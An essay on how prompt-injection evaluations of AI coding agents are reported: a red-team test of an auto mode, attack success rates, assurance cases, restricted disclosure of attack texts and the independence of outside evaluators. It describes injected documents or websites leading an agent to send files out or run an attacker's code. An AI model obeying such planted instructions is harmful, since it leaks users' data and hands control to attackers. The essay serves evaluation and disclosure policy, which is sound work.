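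> Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code 2.1.205 in auto mode with Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, all at high reasoning effort. The firm ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times on each model. An attack counted as successful if it caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or fraud, and none of the 720 attempts on each model did. If the scenarios are independent, this puts the success rate for attacks of this kind below about 4%, with 95% confidence. The same attacks succeeded 42 times in 720 against a competing product. The attacks came from work on an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt to auto mode. In August 2026, a researcher published an attack built for auto mode that worked in at least three of five runs. The test left out the safeguards in Anthropic's browser extension, and Anthropic did not publish how much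 legitimate work auto mode blocked during the test. These results apply to the software available on 17 July 2026, and any change to the models or the classifier would require a new test.

A report with room for only one sentence could read: "Attacks built for an older model failed in all 720 attempts per model, but a later attack built for auto mode succeeded."

The longer version includes both what was impressive about the result and its limits. A harsher rewrite, such as "up to 4% of attacks get through", would also mislead, because many readers would mistake the upper bound for an estimate.

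Of the missing figures, the amount of legitimate work blocked is the hardest to estimate from what Anthropic has published. Its post reports that at Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included an action that the classifier blocked. The post presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But the figure could also be 10% if most of the blocked actions were harmless. Grading a random sample of them by hand would give an estimate of how many were harmless.

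### Joining the evidence to a claim

The rewritten statement describes a test, but an operator needs to know, for example, whether it can safely connect an agent to the company's email. An assurance case links the test to that question by setting out a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that joins them, so that other people can challenge each part. tairc recommends publishing an assurance case instead of a collection of attacks, with enough evidence "to make the safety claim contestable".

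Here is an invented example for a company with an email assistant:

- **Claim:** An email from a stranger cannot make the assistant send customer records outside the company.
- **Evidence:** Program code rejects every outside address, and in 200 test attempts it never let a message through.
- **Argument:** Email is the only way for data to leave the assistant, so blocking outside addresses keeps the records inside.

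A reviewer could accept all of this evidence and still reject the argument, for example because the assistant can also send calendar invitations to outsiders. The company would then have to extend the block to invitations or narrow the claim to email. Another thousand attempts on the email tool would not have exposed the problem. The argument in the auto mode evaluation is also weaker than its evidence, because it assumes that real attackers resemble the tested ones.

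A review outside the field of prompt injection shows how such a challenge can work. METR (2026) examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic argues that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development is very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR published its original review and an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. It also tried to mark the conclusions that depended on non-public evidence, so readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

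The developer usually writes the assurance case and can choose a claim to suit the available evidence, so readers should check whether the claim is the one they need before they check the evidence.

### How much of an attack to publish

Reviewers can challenge a test more effectively if they can see the attacks. But publishing an attack that still works helps criminals use it. It also spoils the test, because developers can train their models on the published attack and get a better score without making the models safer against other attacks. If developers withhold everything, outsiders can't check the results, and bad results can go unreported.

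tairc proposes a public report and a restricted technical record, with a separate package for whoever has to repair the system:

| Document | Who can read it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public report | Anyone | Versions, types of scenario, scoring rules, results on ordinary tasks, kinds of failure, retest status, remaining risk |
| Restricted record | People responsible for checking, repair, oversight or disclosure | Exact attack texts, full transcripts, confidential settings, weaknesses that are still open |
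| Repair package | The affected provider or system owner | The minimum needed to reproduce and fix the problem |

Gray Swan divided its competition data similarly. It published the test software but withheld most of the attack texts, releasing only those that had failed on every closed model. Each partner developer received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and the UK and US government institutes received everything. Dziemian and colleagues also offer to run the full benchmark on request, so a researcher can get a score without seeing the attacks.

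Chang and colleagues withhold less, and plan to release their generated cases and the software that produced them. They acknowledge that others could misuse these but think the benefit to defenders is greater. They ran their tests in simulated environments, which lowers the risk, although some cases worked on a current model.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private: malicious people could use it, or it may be commercially sensitive. Only withholding information for the first reason protects users. Stating which reason applies to each omission makes it harder to withhold an embarrassing result by claiming that publishing it would be dangerous.

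Security researchers already delay the release of dangerous findings through a practice called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a weakness privately, and the details become public after the company has had time to repair it. NIST's Special Publication 800-216 recommends formal procedures for this in US federal systems, and tairc applies the same logic to prompt injection.

Waiting for a repair before publishing the details of a weakness works less well for prompt injection than for ordinary software bugs. Once users have installed a patch for an ordinary bug, the published details do little harm. An updated prompt-injection classifier may block the reported wording but miss a variation, so nobody can be sure when the repair is complete. If publication has to wait for a complete repair, it may never happen. Setting a fixed publication date avoids this problem. If the weakness is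 still open on that date, the company can publish what went wrong and what users could lose, while restricting access to the exact attack text.

### Can a restricted record hide failures?

tairc raises the main objection to its own proposal, which is that a confidential annex "can become a place where adverse evidence disappears". Its answer is to attach duties to the secrecy. Whoever withholds the details must still disclose that a serious failure occurred and which version it affected. The public report must also describe the protection that failed, whether the attack completed a harmful action, whether testers reproduced it and whether a repair exists.

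These duties help only if someone outside the company can compare the public report with the restricted record. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its offices and internal tools. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR will publish its results, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

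In November, OpenAI announced pilots with the outside assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

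Some evaluators have negotiated the right to describe such restrictions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out in advance what Transluce's staff will assess, what they expect to publish and under what conditions they will work, so readers can ask why if an expected result never appears. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

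Critics doubt these evaluators are independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The post cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. It also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end its access at any time.

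The objection about access is the hardest to answer. METR can disclose its social ties, and readers can allow for them, but disclosure doesn't help if the company can remove an evaluator who finds something damaging. A law or a contract that guarantees access for a fixed period would reduce this problem. Even a fully independent evaluator doesn't give the public the evidence. Brinsa complains that the public got only the verdict from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

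The Apollo and Transluce pilots are about whether models behave as their developers intend, so they are examples of how to arrange access, not evidence about prompt injection. Anthropic published the results of the auto mode evaluation itself, and its post doesn't say whether Trajectory Labs could have published them if they had been bad. Knowing this would help readers a lot in deciding how much weight to give the zero, because a developer that can suppress bad results will publish mostly good ones, even if every test is fair.

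### When a finding is "working as designed"

All of these safeguards depend on someone classifying a finding as a failure. When Rehberger reported his attack on auto mode, Anthropic told him the product was working as designed. A company that classifies a report this way has nothing to repair, so it has no repair date and no obvious reason to add the finding to its list of known failures. The duty to disclose may not apply either, since the company can argue that no protection failed.

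Such a classification is sometimes correct. Chang and colleagues point out that the same text can be an injection in one setting and a legitimate instruction in another, depending on what the user wants and what the system's rules allow. If a user asks for a summary of a document, a request inside it to send a file is only something to report. If the user asks the agent to carry out the document's instructions, sending the file may be what the user wants. A developer can also reasonably decide that one component isn't meant to stop every attack.

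But the user's loss is the same whatever the developer calls it. A better rule would base disclosure on harm and require the report to include any reproducible attack that steals data or runs an attacker's code. The developer could add that it considers the behaviour intended and explain why. An outside evaluator could judge disputed cases, much as OpenAI has a dispute procedure for its assessors.

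The classification should also change what the developer claims. If the product's design allows a hostile website to sometimes get its code to run, the developer should report that limit next to the 0% result as well as in the documentation. A developer that relies on a sandbox to contain such attacks should say whether the sandbox is on by default and publish results with it switched on.
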